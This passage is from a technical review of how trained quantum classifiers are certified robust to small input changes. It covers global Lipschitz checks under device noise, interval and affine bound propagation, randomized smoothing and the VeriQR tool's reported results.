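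ρ_ψ = εψ + (1 − ε)σ  and  ρ_φ = εφ + (1 − ε)σ.

When we subtract one mixture from the other, σ cancels and leaves ε(ψ − φ). The trace distance between the mixtures is therefore ε, and the distance between their outcome distributions is K*ε. If K*ε is greater than δ, the pair violates global robustness, so δ ≥ K*ε is a necessary condition. Since σ can be any state, one kernel gives infinitely many violating pairs.

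In the one-qubit classifier from the 2020 paper, for example, the gate adds 0.4835 to the angle t, so the kernel consists of the states with t = −0.4835 and t = 2.658, which the gate turns into |0⟩ and |1⟩. If ε = 0.01, δ = 0.005 and σ is the centre of category a, the two mixtures give outcome 0 with probabilities of 54.8% and 53.8%. The difference of 0.01 exceeds δ, but both mixtures get the label a. If σ is instead an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩, the probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5%, and the labels differ.

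All these pairs are mixed states, but a kernel also gives pure ones. The states

cos θ|ψ⟩ + sin θ|φ⟩  and  sin θ|ψ⟩ + cos θ|φ⟩, with cos 2θ = ε,

also differ by exactly ε(ψ − φ). Limiting the inputs to pure states therefore leaves K* unchanged. VeriQR accordingly lets users choose between pure and mixed states only for the local check.

The Lipschitz constant can be smaller when the inputs are limited to encoded data. In the fairness paper, each feature has its own qubit, so no applicant's state is entangled, but the eigenvectors of W_A may be entangled. K* is still a valid upper bound for real applicants, but a failed check does not prove that the model treats any two of them differently. *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning* (2025) instead bounds the change in output relative to the change in the classical input data.

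### Two classes, with and without noise

With two classes, only one matrix matters. The sets {1} and {2} give W₁ and W₂ = I − W₁, which have the same gap between their largest and smallest eigenvalues, so

K* = λ_max(W₁) − λ_min(W₁).

In a noiseless circuit U with a projective measurement, W₁ is U†PU, where P is the projector for label 1. Because U is unitary, W₁ has the same eigenvalues as P, which are 0 and 1. K* is therefore 1 for every setting of the circuit, trained or random, and the check only requires δ to be at least ε.

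Noise can narrow the gap. Suppose the classifier reads its label from one qubit, with outcome 0 for label 1, and a depolarizing channel acts on that qubit just before the measurement. In VeriQR's definition, X and Y each occur with probability p/3 and swap the two outcomes, while Z leaves them alone. The readout matrix |0⟩⟨0| therefore becomes

(1 − 2p/3)|0⟩⟨0| + (2p/3)|1⟩⟨1|.

Its eigenvalues are 1 − 2p/3 and 2p/3, so K* = 1 − 4p/3. The same calculation gives K* for the other standard channels, for flip probabilities up to one half:

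| Noise on the readout qubit | K* | K* at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Phase flip | 1 | 1 |
| Depolarizing | 1 − 4p/3 | 0.9333 |
| Bit flip | 1 − 2p | 0.9 |

Lin and colleagues report a matching value of 0.93333 for an eight-qubit circuit with depolarizing noise at p = 0.05. The circuit comes from a calculation of the binding energy of hydrogen chains. For the same circuit with phase-flip noise at p = 0.025, they report a K* of exactly 1.

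Phase flips have no effect just before the measurement, but they can matter earlier in the circuit. A Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition, also turns a phase flip before it into a bit flip after it. If there is a Hadamard gate between the phase-flip channel and the measurement, K* drops to 1 − 2p. In the fairness paper, the noise acts after the first block of rotation gates, and phase flips with probability 0.01 lower K* to 0.969 for a credit-scoring model.

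The fairness paper also considers depolarizing noise on the whole register, which maps ρ to (1 − p)ρ + pI/N, where N is the dimension. This noise turns W_A into (1 − p)W_A plus a multiple of the identity. The identity term shifts all the eigenvalues equally and so doesn't affect K*, but the factor 1 − p reduces K* to (1 − p)K*. For a single qubit, this agrees with the table after adjusting for the two definitions of p.

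More generally, adding noise to a noiseless circuit never increases K*. Pulling a measurement matrix back through a channel cannot raise its largest eigenvalue or lower its smallest, so the gap between them cannot grow. A noisier model is therefore easier to certify as globally robust, though this does not make it a better classifier.

### More than two labels

For each set of labels, the algorithm in the fairness paper adds up the matrices W_c, finds the two extreme eigenvalues and keeps the largest gap. The paper puts the worst-case cost at the order of

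N⁵ + 2^|C| |C| N²,

where |C| is the number of labels. The first term is the cost of computing the matrices W_c, and the second is the cost of going through the sets.

With two labels, the second term is negligible. With ten, there are 1,024 sets of labels, but checking 511 is enough because a set and its complement have the same gap and the empty set has a gap of zero. With 100 labels, there are too many sets for any computer to check.

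A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle entirely. Delsol and colleagues proved that the contraction coefficient is NP-hard to approximate, even for channels that, like classifiers, have quantum inputs and classical outputs. This holds for any approximation guaranteed to reach more than about 80% of the true value. The result is for the worst case and assumes that the number of outcomes can grow, so it does not apply to classifiers with two labels.

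A verifier can still certify a model with many labels by using an upper bound K ≥ K*, because δ ≥ Kε is sufficient. Delsol and colleagues construct a sequence of semidefinite programs whose upper bounds converge to the exact value. An older and simpler bound uses the quantum Doeblin coefficient, which is positive only if the channel brings every pair of states closer together. *Quantum Doeblin Coefficients* (2025) proves the converse for one-qubit channels, but Delsol and colleagues give a larger channel for which it fails. The first program in their sequence gave a tighter bound than the Doeblin coefficient in every example they tried.

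### Tensor networks

Even with two labels, the matrix W₁ soon becomes too large to store as qubits are added. The largest model in the fairness paper's main experiments has 27 qubits, so its W₁ has 2⁵⁴ entries. At 16 bytes per entry, the matrix would take up about 288 million gigabytes, and the server had 2,048 gigabytes. A single 27-qubit state vector takes up only about two gigabytes.

Guan and colleagues therefore use the power method, which needs only vectors and a way to multiply them by W₁. It starts with an arbitrary vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by W₁ and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication increases the component along the top eigenvector relative to the others, so the vector gradually turns towards that eigenvector. Applying the method to I − W₁ gives the smallest eigenvalue of W₁.

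A tensor network carries out the multiplication without building the matrix. It stores each gate as a small array with one index for each incoming or outgoing qubit. A two-qubit gate has four indices and 16 entries. When the output of one gate is the input of the next, their arrays share an index, and the program combines them by summing over that index.

The network for W₁ contains the circuit, then the readout matrix, then a mirror image of the circuit. Each noise channel appears in both halves, and an extra index that runs over its Kraus operators joins the two copies. This avoids listing the Kraus operators for the whole circuit. With depolarizing noise on each of 27 qubits, there would be 4²⁷ of them, or about 18 quadrillion.

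The network can also be much smaller than the circuit, because a gate that cannot influence the measured qubit cancels with its mirror image. Many gates cancel this way in a shallow circuit with a single readout qubit. The 27-qubit models were of this type, with one layer of gates between neighbouring qubits and one layer that merges pairs of qubits. Fewer gates cancel in deep circuits with many long-range gates, and the intermediate arrays can again grow exponentially.

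The power method can make a model look more robust than it is. Its estimate of the largest eigenvalue approaches the true value from below, and its estimate of the smallest from above, so after an early stop the computed K* is too low and a model may pass when it should fail. The VeriQR results fit this pattern. Lin and colleagues compare tensor-network values with those from full matrices in 28 cases, and the tensor-network value is lower in 27 and equal in the other.

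Most of the differences are small, but for an income-prediction model with phase-flip noise, the tensor network gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.860 and the full matrix gives 0.885. At ε = 0.05, the tensor-network value would certify the model for δ = 0.0435, but the full-matrix value requires δ to be at least 0.0442. A failed check is still reliable, because the approximate eigenvectors are valid quantum states and anyone can compute the distance between their outputs. But a sound certificate of robustness needs an upper bound on K*, which the power method does not provide.

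### What K* leaves out

K* does not depend on where the decision boundary lies. All noiseless two-class classifiers with projective measurements have K* = 1, however close their training data lie to the boundary. The one-qubit classifier, which outputs 54.4% for the centre of category a, has the same K* as one that reaches 90%. Lin and colleagues recommend the global check for regression models, whose outputs are probabilities, and the local check for classifiers. The 2026 survey by Guan and Ying covers only the local check and lists fairness among the directions for future work.

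K* can contribute to a local guarantee if we also know the outcome probabilities of an input. No label's probability can change by more than K* times the trace distance, so the label is safe within a trace distance of

(p₁ − p₂)/(2K*).

With K* = 1, this is the trace-distance guarantee from the hypothesis-testing paper. A smaller K* enlarges the safe distance only if the lead p₁ − p₂ does not shrink with it, and noise usually reduces both.

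A useless model can also have a low K*. If a classifier gives every input the same label with certainty, W₁ is either the identity or zero. All its eigenvalues are equal, so K* is 0 and the model passes for every ε and δ. The same is true of a model that ignores its input and picks a label at random.

Such a model is not always detectable from its accuracy. In the German Credit dataset, which Guan and colleagues used for credit scoring, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. A model that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time and have a perfect K* of 0. The trained models in the fairness paper were right for 68% to 73% of the test applicants, with K* between 0.969 and 1.

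How well the check tests fairness also depends on how the encoding represents similarity between people. The fairness paper divides each feature by its maximum value and rotates the corresponding qubit by up to half a turn. For a numerical feature, a trace distance of 0.01 then corresponds to a difference of about 0.6% of the maximum. A yes/no feature coded as 0 or 1 puts its qubit in either |0⟩ or |1⟩. If sex is coded this way, a man and a woman with otherwise identical records are at trace distance 1, the maximum possible. A check at ε = 0.01 therefore does not compare them directly, and a model with K* close to 1 could pass at δ = 0.01 while approving one and rejecting the other.

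## Proofs for classical data encoded into a circuit

The guarantees for a single input cover every quantum state within some infidelity of it. An attacker who alters pixels or sensor readings before they reach the quantum computer has a much smaller choice of states, because the altered data must still pass through the encoding. A density matrix of 8 qubits has 65,535 free parameters, while a 16 × 16 image stored in the amplitudes of those qubits has only 255.

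The nearest state with a different label may therefore be one that no image can produce, in which case the guarantee over images is larger than the guarantee over states. In the one-qubit classifier from the 2020 paper by Guan and colleagues, however, the nearest state on the decision boundary has t = 1.087, which is a possible data value.

A verifier can turn a guarantee about states into one about data by bounding how far the encoded state can move when the data change by at most ε, then checking that this distance lies within the verified margin. Suppose each of N features rotates its own qubit by an angle equal to the feature's value. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε, the old and new states have fidelity cos²ᴺ(ε/2), so the infidelity is about Nε²/4. For a shift of 0.01 radians, the quick bound is enough to certify any two-class input whose label probability is at least 52% with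 16 features, or 58% with 256.

This argument needs one encoded state followed by a fixed channel. Many circuits instead enter the data several times, with trained gates in between, a design known as data re-uploading. It lets even a single qubit act as a universal classifier. *A PAC-Bayesian approach to generalization for quantum models* (2026) writes the output of such a circuit as

ρ_out(x) = (φ_m ∘ ℰ_m^x ∘ … ∘ φ_1 ∘ ℰ_1^x)(ρ₀),

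where the channels ℰ_j^x enter the data x and the channels φ_j contain the trained gates. The starting state ρ₀ is the same for every input, so a check that varies ρ₀ gives no information about changes to the data. Treating the state after the first encoding layer as the input does not help either, because an attacker who changes x also changes every later encoding layer.

A verifier could split the circuit after the last encoding layer, since the gates after it don't depend on the data. It would then have to bound how far a change in the data can move the state at that point. If three encoding layers each rotate a qubit by x with nothing in between, the qubit turns by 3x, and a small data change causes nine times the infidelity it would with one layer. Trained gates between the layers can make the rotations partly cancel, so the size of the effect depends on the circuit.

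### Lipschitz bounds in the data

Berberich, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Training robust and generalizable quantum models*, bound the effect of a data change on re-uploading circuits directly. Gate j in their circuits is

U_j(x) = exp(−i(w_j·x + θ_j)H_j),

where H_j is a fixed Hermitian matrix, and training sets both the weights w_j and the offset θ_j. The output f(x) is the average value of a measured observable M, and its sign gives the label. They prove that

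|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖, with L = 2‖M‖ Σ_j ‖w_j‖‖H_j‖.

The proof differentiates the circuit with the product rule, which gives one term per gate. In each term, the differentiated gate contributes a factor of at most ‖w_j‖‖H_j‖, and the other gates are unitary, so they leave lengths unchanged. The measurement contributes a factor of 2‖M‖, and the resulting bound does not depend on the offsets θ_j.

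The label therefore cannot change while ‖x′ − x‖ is below |f(x)|/L. The most strongly regularised model in the paper has L = 3.67, so an input with f(x) = 0.5 keeps its label for changes of size up to 0.136. Since |f(x)| is at most 1 in this model, the method cannot guarantee any input's label for changes larger than 0.27.

The bound can be loose. If N features each rotate their own qubit, the formula gives L = N for Euclidean distance. But a data change of fixed length cannot rotate every qubit by the full amount, and accounting for this gives L = √N.

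To train more robust models, Berberich and colleagues add the penalty λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖²‖H_j‖² to the loss. They tested this on a simulated 3-qubit circuit with three layers, using 200 training points and 1,000 test points. The task was to classify whether points in a square lay inside a circle. For each test point they drew 200 random perturbations and counted the point as correct only if the model classified all 200 correctly. The model with λ = 0.5 was less accurate than the unpenalised one on clean data but more accurate under large perturbations, while the model with λ = 0.2 was more accurate than the unpenalised one at almost all perturbation sizes. These results are not certified accuracies, because 200 random samples can miss an adversarial example.

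The paper also argues that training has limited influence on the robustness of a circuit with a fixed encoding, because L depends only on weights that training cannot change. This is true of the bound, but training can still change the actual sensitivity. For example, if the data rotate a qubit from |0⟩ by an angle x about the Y axis, the expected value of Z is cos x, while that of Y is 0 for every x. A trained gate can switch the circuit between measuring Z and measuring Y, and L is 1 in both cases.

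Berberich and colleagues leave out device noise and treat hardware errors as a separate problem. The same L remains valid if fixed noise channels act between the gates, because no channel can increase the trace distance between two states. However, noise usually brings f(x) closer to zero, which reduces the safe distance |f(x)|/L.

### Smoothing the encoding

*Certifiably Robust Encoding Schemes* (Saxena, Wollschläger et al., 2024) instead adapts randomized smoothing to make the encoding less sensitive. This method, developed for neural networks, averages a classifier's outputs over many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added. The average changes slowly with the input, even if the original classifier's output does not.

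On a quantum computer, a noise channel can do the averaging. Take the basis in which the encoding gate is diagonal, and let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the matrix that generates it. The data enter the density matrix only through factors exp(−i(λ_i − λ_j)x) in entry (i, j). Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies that entry by

exp(−σ²(λ_i − λ_j)²/2).

The diagonal entries stay the same and the off-diagonal entries shrink, which is phase damping. For a single qubit rotated by an angle x, this is a phase flip in the basis of the rotation axis with probability p = (1 − e^(−σ²/2))/2. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 corresponds to p ≈ 0.059.

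Suppose the smoothed classifier gives an input its label with probability p₁ > ½, and the data enter the circuit m times. Saxena and colleagues prove that the label is safe for every data change of Euclidean length below

σΦ⁻¹(p₁)/√m,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The factor √m arises because each encoding layer has its own independent noise. The proof therefore treats x as m separate copies, and shifting all of them by a distance d moves the combined point by √m·d. For σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.8, the safe distance is 0.42 with one encoding layer and 0.21 with four.

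A larger σ widens the guarantee but also pushes p₁ towards ½. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and TwoMoons (points in two interlocking crescents), the amount of smoothing strongly affected both clean and certified accuracy. Like the quick bound, the theorem assumes exact probabilities.

The proof allows any fixed channel after the encoding, including device noise. However, the damping at the encoding gates must be at least as strong as the verifier assumes, because the formula overestimates the safe distance if the damping is weaker. Stronger damping keeps the certificate valid, since the verifier can count the excess as part of the later circuit.

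### Propagating intervals through a trained circuit

In *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits*, Assolini, Marzari and colleagues (2025) verify trained circuits with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Their verifier replaces each feature x_i with the interval [x_i − ε, x_i + ε]. After every gate, it computes intervals that are certain to contain the real and imaginary parts of each amplitude, and at the end it computes such an interval for the probability of each label. The input is robust if the lower bound for its label's probability exceeds the upper bound for every other label's. Encoding gates can appear anywhere in the circuit, so the method covers data re-uploading.

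The paper works through a two-qubit circuit with features 6.0 and 2.7 and ε = 0.5:

| Calculation | Probability of label 0 | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Intervals, gate by gate | 0.126 to 0.640 | 0.407 to 1.221 |
| Trained gates multiplied together first | 0.165 to 0.462 | 0.448 to 1.108 |
| Same, with the first feature's interval split in two | 0.176 to 0.444 | 0.461 to 1.041 |

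Assolini and colleagues certify the input only after the split, when the two intervals no longer overlap. The previous row is already enough to certify it, because the two probabilities sum to one. If the probability of label 0 never exceeds 0.462, the probability of label 1 is always at least 0.538.

Some of the upper limits exceed one because interval arithmetic treats the amplitudes as independent, although their squares must sum to one. If the squares of n real numbers sum to one, the numbers can sum to at most √n, but interval arithmetic allows n. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Multiplying the trained gates together first reduces the number of steps at which this error can grow, and splitting an interval reduces the error at each step.

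The paper also proves that exact verification over classical data is NP-hard. A feature that rotates a qubit by 0 or π can represent a logical variable, and a circuit can evaluate a logical formula on such qubits. Finding data that change the output is then as hard as finding values that satisfy the formula. This hardness result is consistent with the convex program for the exact radius, which takes time exponential in the number of qubits.

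For each model, Assolini and colleagues searched for the largest ε they could certify on each of ten random test inputs. For two classifiers that distinguish two species of iris from four measurements, ε averaged 0.075 and 0.124. On MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, it averaged 0.0048 for telling 0 from 1 and 0.0022 for telling 2 from 6. The four models had test accuracies of 76%, 100%, 95% and 78%, but Assolini and colleagues did not report certified accuracy over a whole test set.

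The paper interprets the drop from irises to digits as a sign that small perturbations matter more in high dimensions. That may be so, but the method gives only a lower bound on the perturbation a model tolerates, and the intervals probably also become looser with 16 features.

The method does not cover device noise. It computes intervals for the 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit pure state, but a noisy circuit would need intervals for the 4ⁿ entries of a density matrix. VeriQR's state-based check does include device noise.

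### Training with certified bounds

A verifier can certify few inputs if training has left them close to the decision boundary. Andrews, Kim and Mishra (2026), in *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, therefore compute the bounds during training and adjust the circuit to improve them. Their models store an image in the amplitudes of a state, and the perturbation changes each amplitude by at most ε. The calculation has four steps:

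1. **Rotation gates.** For the lower limit of each new amplitude, multiply positive matrix entries by the old lower limits and negative entries by the old upper limits. For the upper limit, do the reverse.
2. **CNOT gates.** These only permute the amplitudes, so the intervals change places without growing.
3. **Measurement.** Square the real and imaginary parts and add them up to bound the probabilities. The score of a class is 2P(0) − 1, where P(0) is the probability of outcome 0 on one qubit.
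4. **Comparison.** Certify the image if the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limits for all other classes.

The intervals can grow quickly in the first step. A rotation with matrix entries of ±1/√2 widens them by a factor of √2, and a layer of such rotations on ten qubits widens them by a factor of 32. The true perturbation keeps its length because the gates are unitary.

Affine arithmetic avoids most of this growth. It writes each amplitude as a central value plus a weighted sum of shared variables between −1 and 1, which represent the unknown changes to the input. If one gate undoes another, their effects on the weights cancel, whereas intervals would widen twice. The gates are linear, so the method introduces no error before the measurement. Squaring the amplitudes to get probabilities requires an approximation with an extra error term. The bounds are tighter than those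 from intervals but take longer to compute.

The training loss is

κ · (loss on the clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores),

where the worst-case scores combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for the others. Training lasts 30 epochs (passes through the data). The first five use only the clean loss, and over the next 15, κ falls to its target while ε rises from zero. An alternative robust loss, the margin loss, penalises the model whenever the worst-case gap between the correct class and its closest rival is below 0.2.

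The table gives MNIST results for eight-layer circuits trained with the margin loss, κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies.

| Qubits | Classes | Interval: test accuracy | Interval: certified | Affine: test accuracy | Affine: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 97.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
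| 6 | 2 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 99.5% | 69.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 98.0% | 81.0% | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 82.7% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 59.0% | 34.2% | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| 8 | 8 | 24.6% | 8.0% | 62.2% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 10.8% | 1.5% |

Affine arithmetic certifies nearly every image for two-class models up to 8 qubits. The ten-class models do no better than guessing even on clean images, so there is little to certify. With the same two-class, 10-qubit setup, affine arithmetic certified 91.1% of images on FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing) and 75.3% on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

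Andrews and colleagues also attacked each model with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples. The share of images that are both correctly classified and robust lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the 8-qubit, two-class model trained with interval arithmetic, these are 69.5% and 99.4%, so most of the uncertified images may well be robust.

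An ε of 0.001 also allows a larger perturbation when the register has more qubits. It can move a state with N amplitudes by a distance of √N·ε, which is 0.004 for 4 qubits and 0.032 for 10. Part of the decline with qubit number is therefore due to a stronger attack.

A guarantee over all nearby states can be computed without interval arithmetic. For 10 qubits, the trace distance is at most 0.032, and the gap between two class scores can change by at most four times this amount, so any image with a score gap above 0.13 is safe. Andrews and colleagues set the 0.2 target at about 80% of the typical worst-case gap in models trained without the margin loss, which implies a typical gap of 0.25. If the 10-qubit models have similar gaps, this bound could certify many images that interval arithmetic misses. A guarantee designed for classical data can thus be weaker than one over all nearby states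 when its approximations are loose.

Certified accuracy depends strongly on ε. With 6 qubits, four classes and four layers, it falls from 85.2% at ε = 0.001 to 4.6% at ε = 0.01, while test accuracy stays near 88%. Lowering κ gives the worst-case loss more weight, which can raise certified accuracy. With 8 qubits, four classes and two layers, lowering κ from 0.9 to 0.1 raised certified accuracy from 37.0% to 44.6% but reduced test accuracy from 68.3% to 55.0%. These results come from noiseless simulations, and the bounds do not include device noise.

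### How margins change with the number of qubits

The certified models have at most 10 qubits. Theoretical results on the robustness of larger classifiers differ widely depending on the inputs considered. Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, attribute the most pessimistic result to Liu and Wittek (2020), who considered states drawn uniformly at random from all pure states. For such inputs, the perturbation needed to change a label shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits.

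The quick bound gives the same rate. Suppose a two-class model outputs y = p₁ − p₂, the difference between its label probabilities, and assigns half of the possible measurement outcomes to each class. For a random state in dimension d = 2ⁿ, y has mean zero and variance 1/(d + 1), so its typical size is about 2^(−n/2). For small y, the quick bound is y²/4, which is typically about 0.0002 for 10 qubits and 0.0000002 for 20.

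Such inputs would be hard to classify even without an attacker. With 20 qubits, a typical lead would need about nine million shots to reach three standard errors.

Liao and colleagues (2021) instead modeled realistic data as states generated by a smooth function from Gaussian random variables. Images of digits, for example, vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant and thickness, and fill only a small part of the space of states. For states generated this way, the perturbation needed to change a label shrinks only polynomially with the number of qubits.

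If a classifier's label depends only on a measurement of the first qubit, with no other gates, its margin on random states shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. If the input to the same classifier is instead data encoded by rotating each qubit separately, and the first qubit turns by 0.5 radians from |0⟩, then y = cos 0.5 ≈ 0.88 and the quick bound is 0.26 for any number of qubits.

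Dowling and colleagues assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and that the attacker can change only the classical data. Their first theorem is the trace-distance guarantee from the hypothesis-testing paper, which says that a label stays the same if the encoded state moves by a trace distance within |y|/2, even if the circuit is noisy. The change in the data that this allows depends on the encoding. If each feature has its own qubit, changing all N features by ε moves the state by an amount proportional to √N·ε, so the tolerated ε shrinks as 1/√N. With amplitude encoding and pixel values of order one, the state moves by about ε for any N.

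They then argue that training makes |y| large. If the number of training examples is much larger than T log T, where T is the number of trainable two-qubit gates, average performance on new data is close to that on the training data. A model whose average margin on the training set exceeds ½ should therefore have a similar average margin on new inputs. They conclude that, with high probability, new inputs keep the correct label under any change with a trace distance below ⅛, regardless of the number of qubits.

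The conclusion is too strong, because an average margin does not guarantee the margin of any individual input. A trace distance of ⅛ requires a margin of at least ¼. If half of the inputs have a margin of 0.9 and the other half have a margin of 0.1, the average is ½, but half of the inputs have a margin below ¼. To cover 90% of inputs with this argument, the average margin would have to be at least 0.925. The argument also assumes that training succeeds, and Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that training is a serious problem for large circuits.

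The theorem for strong attacks on only a few features again averages over random states, so it does not guarantee robustness for any particular image. Such an attack is unlikely to succeed if the circuit spreads information slowly between qubits, because a change to one qubit then barely affects the measured one.

Dowling and colleagues also studied universal attacks, in which one fixed change flips the label of every input. If each feature has its own qubit, an attacker can only rotate qubits separately. In a sufficiently chaotic circuit, the operation that would flip every label is highly entangling, so separate rotations cannot come close to it. In simulations of circuits with up to 34 layers, the researchers optimised the rotations on 32,000 inputs and tested them on 10,000 others. With more than 6 qubits, the attacks on deep circuits did no better than random changes, which flip about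 half of the labels.

Circuits made only of Clifford gates, a restricted set that includes CNOT and Hadamard, lack this protection because separate rotations can always flip every label. Even chaotic circuits are not protected against attacks tailored to a single input, for which that input's margin still matters.

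## Verification runs on simulated noisy circuits

A verifier can read a trained circuit from a file, simulate it on an ordinary computer and apply the local or global check to the simulated channel, so it does not need a quantum processor. Guan and colleagues did this for four small classifiers in 2020. Lin and colleagues later did it for a larger collection with VeriQR, which can add device noise to the simulation. For some of these runs, the correct answer is known from theory, so readers can also use the published tables to check the verifiers.

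### Four case studies

The 2020 paper, which appeared at a verification conference in 2021, covers four tasks:

- Sorting single-qubit states into two groups, with 800 training inputs. This is the one-qubit classifier used as an example above.
- Recognising a phase of matter. The inputs are 1,000 ground states (states of lowest energy) of a chain of six spins, and the classifier decides whether each belongs to a particular topological phase.
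- Detecting an excitation. The inputs are 840 six-qubit cluster states, a standard kind of entangled state, each with a rotation on one qubit. The label depends on whether the rotation exceeds a quarter turn in either direction.
- Telling 3 from 6 in 1,000 images of handwritten digits, stored in the amplitudes of eight qubits.

The last three classifiers are quantum convolutional neural networks. In the general design, layers of gates alternate with layers that measure some qubits and use the outcomes to choose which gates to apply to neighbouring qubits. Training accuracy ranged from 97.7% to 100%. None of the four circuits includes device noise, so the change to the input is the only disturbance in these runs.

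Guan and colleagues checked each classifier at four values of ε, and the table shows results for one value per task. "Quick" is the robust accuracy according to the quick bound alone, and "exact" is the robust accuracy after a solver has checked every input that the quick bound failed to certify.

| Task | Qubits | ε | Quick | Exact | Quick time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-qubit states | 1 | 0.001 | 88.13% | 90.00% | 0.005 s | 1.3 s |
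| Phase of matter | 6 | 0.0004 | 98.30% | 98.40% | 1.5 s | 34 s |
| Excitation | 6 | 0.0004 | 97.86% | 100% | 1.3 s | 365 s |
| Digits 3 and 6 | 8 | 0.0004 | 99.20% | 99.30% | 0.08 s | 0.9 s |

The one-qubit classifier labels all its training inputs correctly, but at ε = 0.004 its exact robust accuracy is only 38.9%. The other three classifiers look much more robust, partly because Guan and colleagues tested them at thresholds ten times smaller.

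The solver accounts for almost all of the exact check's running time. In the excitation study, the quick bound left 18 inputs uncertified at ε = 0.0004, and the solver took about 20 seconds for each on a desktop computer. If the time grew at the worst-case rate for semidefinite programs, the same calculation with eight qubits would take about two days per input.

### How VeriQR works

VeriQR is a desktop program with a graphical interface. It accepts NumPy data files, which contain the circuit, the measurement and a labelled dataset. It also accepts files in OpenQASM 2.0, a circuit language from IBM. These contain only the circuit and its measurement, which is enough for the global check. Included scripts translate models from Google's Cirq and Huawei's MindSpore Quantum into OpenQASM.

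A local check then goes through these stages:

1. A parser builds the circuit from the file.
2. A noise generator adds random noise to each qubit, at random points and with random probabilities. Users can add bit flips, phase flips, depolarizing noise, a mixture of the three or their own Kraus operators at the end of the circuit.
3. A constraint generator turns the noisy circuit and the dataset into optimisation problems.
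4. The core verifier applies the quick bound, the exact check or both. It calls a semidefinite-program solver if the user has chosen mixed states, which is the default, and a solver for quadratically constrained programs if the user has chosen pure states.
5. The interface displays the robust accuracy and diagrams of the circuit with and without noise. For handwritten digits, it also displays the adversarial images.

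The program saves every adversarial example in a NumPy file, which users can add to the training data. For a global check, a converter turns the noisy circuit into a tensor network. The verifier then computes the Lipschitz constant K* with the algorithm from Guan et al.'s fairness paper. If the model fails the check, the verifier outputs an adversarial kernel.

In the tool's repository, Lin and colleagues list 50 classifiers that they checked locally. Of these, 45 distinguish between two handwritten digits, with one classifier for each possible pair.

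### Local results

The rows below come from the main local experiments, run on a 72-core workstation. The spin-chain models recognise phases of a quantum magnet, and the clothing model separates T-shirts from ankle boots. Rows with a named noise type also include the tool's random noise.

| Model | Qubits | Added noise | ε | Quick | Exact | Quick time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
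| Single-qubit states | 1 | none | 0.001 | 88.12% | 90.00% | 0.004 s | 2.4 s |
| Single-qubit states | 1 | depolarizing, 0.005 | 0.001 | 87.62% | 90.00% | 0.005 s | 2.7 s |
| Iris species | 4 | none | 0.005 | 98.75% | 100% | 0.001 s | 0.5 s |
| Spin chain | 4 | none | 0.005 | 86.41% | 100% | 0.004 s | 6.5 s |
| Spin chain | 8 | none | 0.005 | 98.44% | 100% | 0.04 s | 2.3 s |
| Spin chain | 8 | bit flip, 0.01 | 0.005 | 96.56% | 100% | 37 s | 42 s |
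| Clothing | 8 | none | 0.001 | 90.60% | 97.40% | 0.04 s | 25 s |
| Clothing | 8 | bit flip, 0.05 | 0.001 | 87.60% | 96.70% | 14 s | 49 s |
| Digits 1 and 3 | 8 | none | 0.003 | 93.80% | 96.00% | 0.05 s | 19 s |
| Digits 1 and 3 | 8 | phase flip, 0.01 | 0.003 | 92.60% | 95.70% | 12 s | 34 s |

Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the quick bound scales well in almost all cases is true of the noiseless circuits, where the bound is between about 60 and 1,700 times faster than the exact check. With added noise on eight qubits, it loses most of this advantage. In the spin-chain row with bit flips, the quick bound takes 37 of the 42 seconds, about a thousand times longer than without noise. Independent flips on eight qubits amount to 2⁸ = 256 Kraus operators for the whole register, so a program that multiplies out full matrices can be expected to slow down.

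### Testing the exact figures

For a pure input, a noiseless circuit and a projective measurement, the quick bound equals the exact robustness radius. The two robust accuracies should then be identical, but in most of the noiseless rows above, the exact robust accuracy is higher.

For the iris model, this does not indicate an error. Lin and colleagues state in the repository that its inputs are mixed states, for which the true radius can exceed the quick bound. The clothing, digit and single-qubit inputs, by contrast, are pure states. Lin and colleagues describe the spin-chain inputs as wavefunctions, which are also pure. The argument still holds when a convolutional circuit includes mid-circuit measurements, because measuring a qubit and choosing a gate by the outcome has the same effect on the other qubits as a controlled gate. The circuit therefore still amounts to a unitary followed by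 a projective measurement.

If the readout is projective in these models, as it is in the four case studies, every input that the quick bound fails to certify has an adversarial example within ε. When the solver certifies some of these inputs, it has missed their adversarial examples. The higher "exact" robust accuracy is then wrong, and the quick bound gives the true value.

For the one-qubit classifier in the 2020 paper, the solver wrongly certified 15 inputs at ε = 0.001 and five to seven at each of the other three thresholds. Judging by how many inputs lie near each threshold, overstating the radius by 0.00005 to 0.0002 would be enough to produce these errors. In the phase-recognition and digit studies, by contrast, the two columns never differ by more than two inputs.

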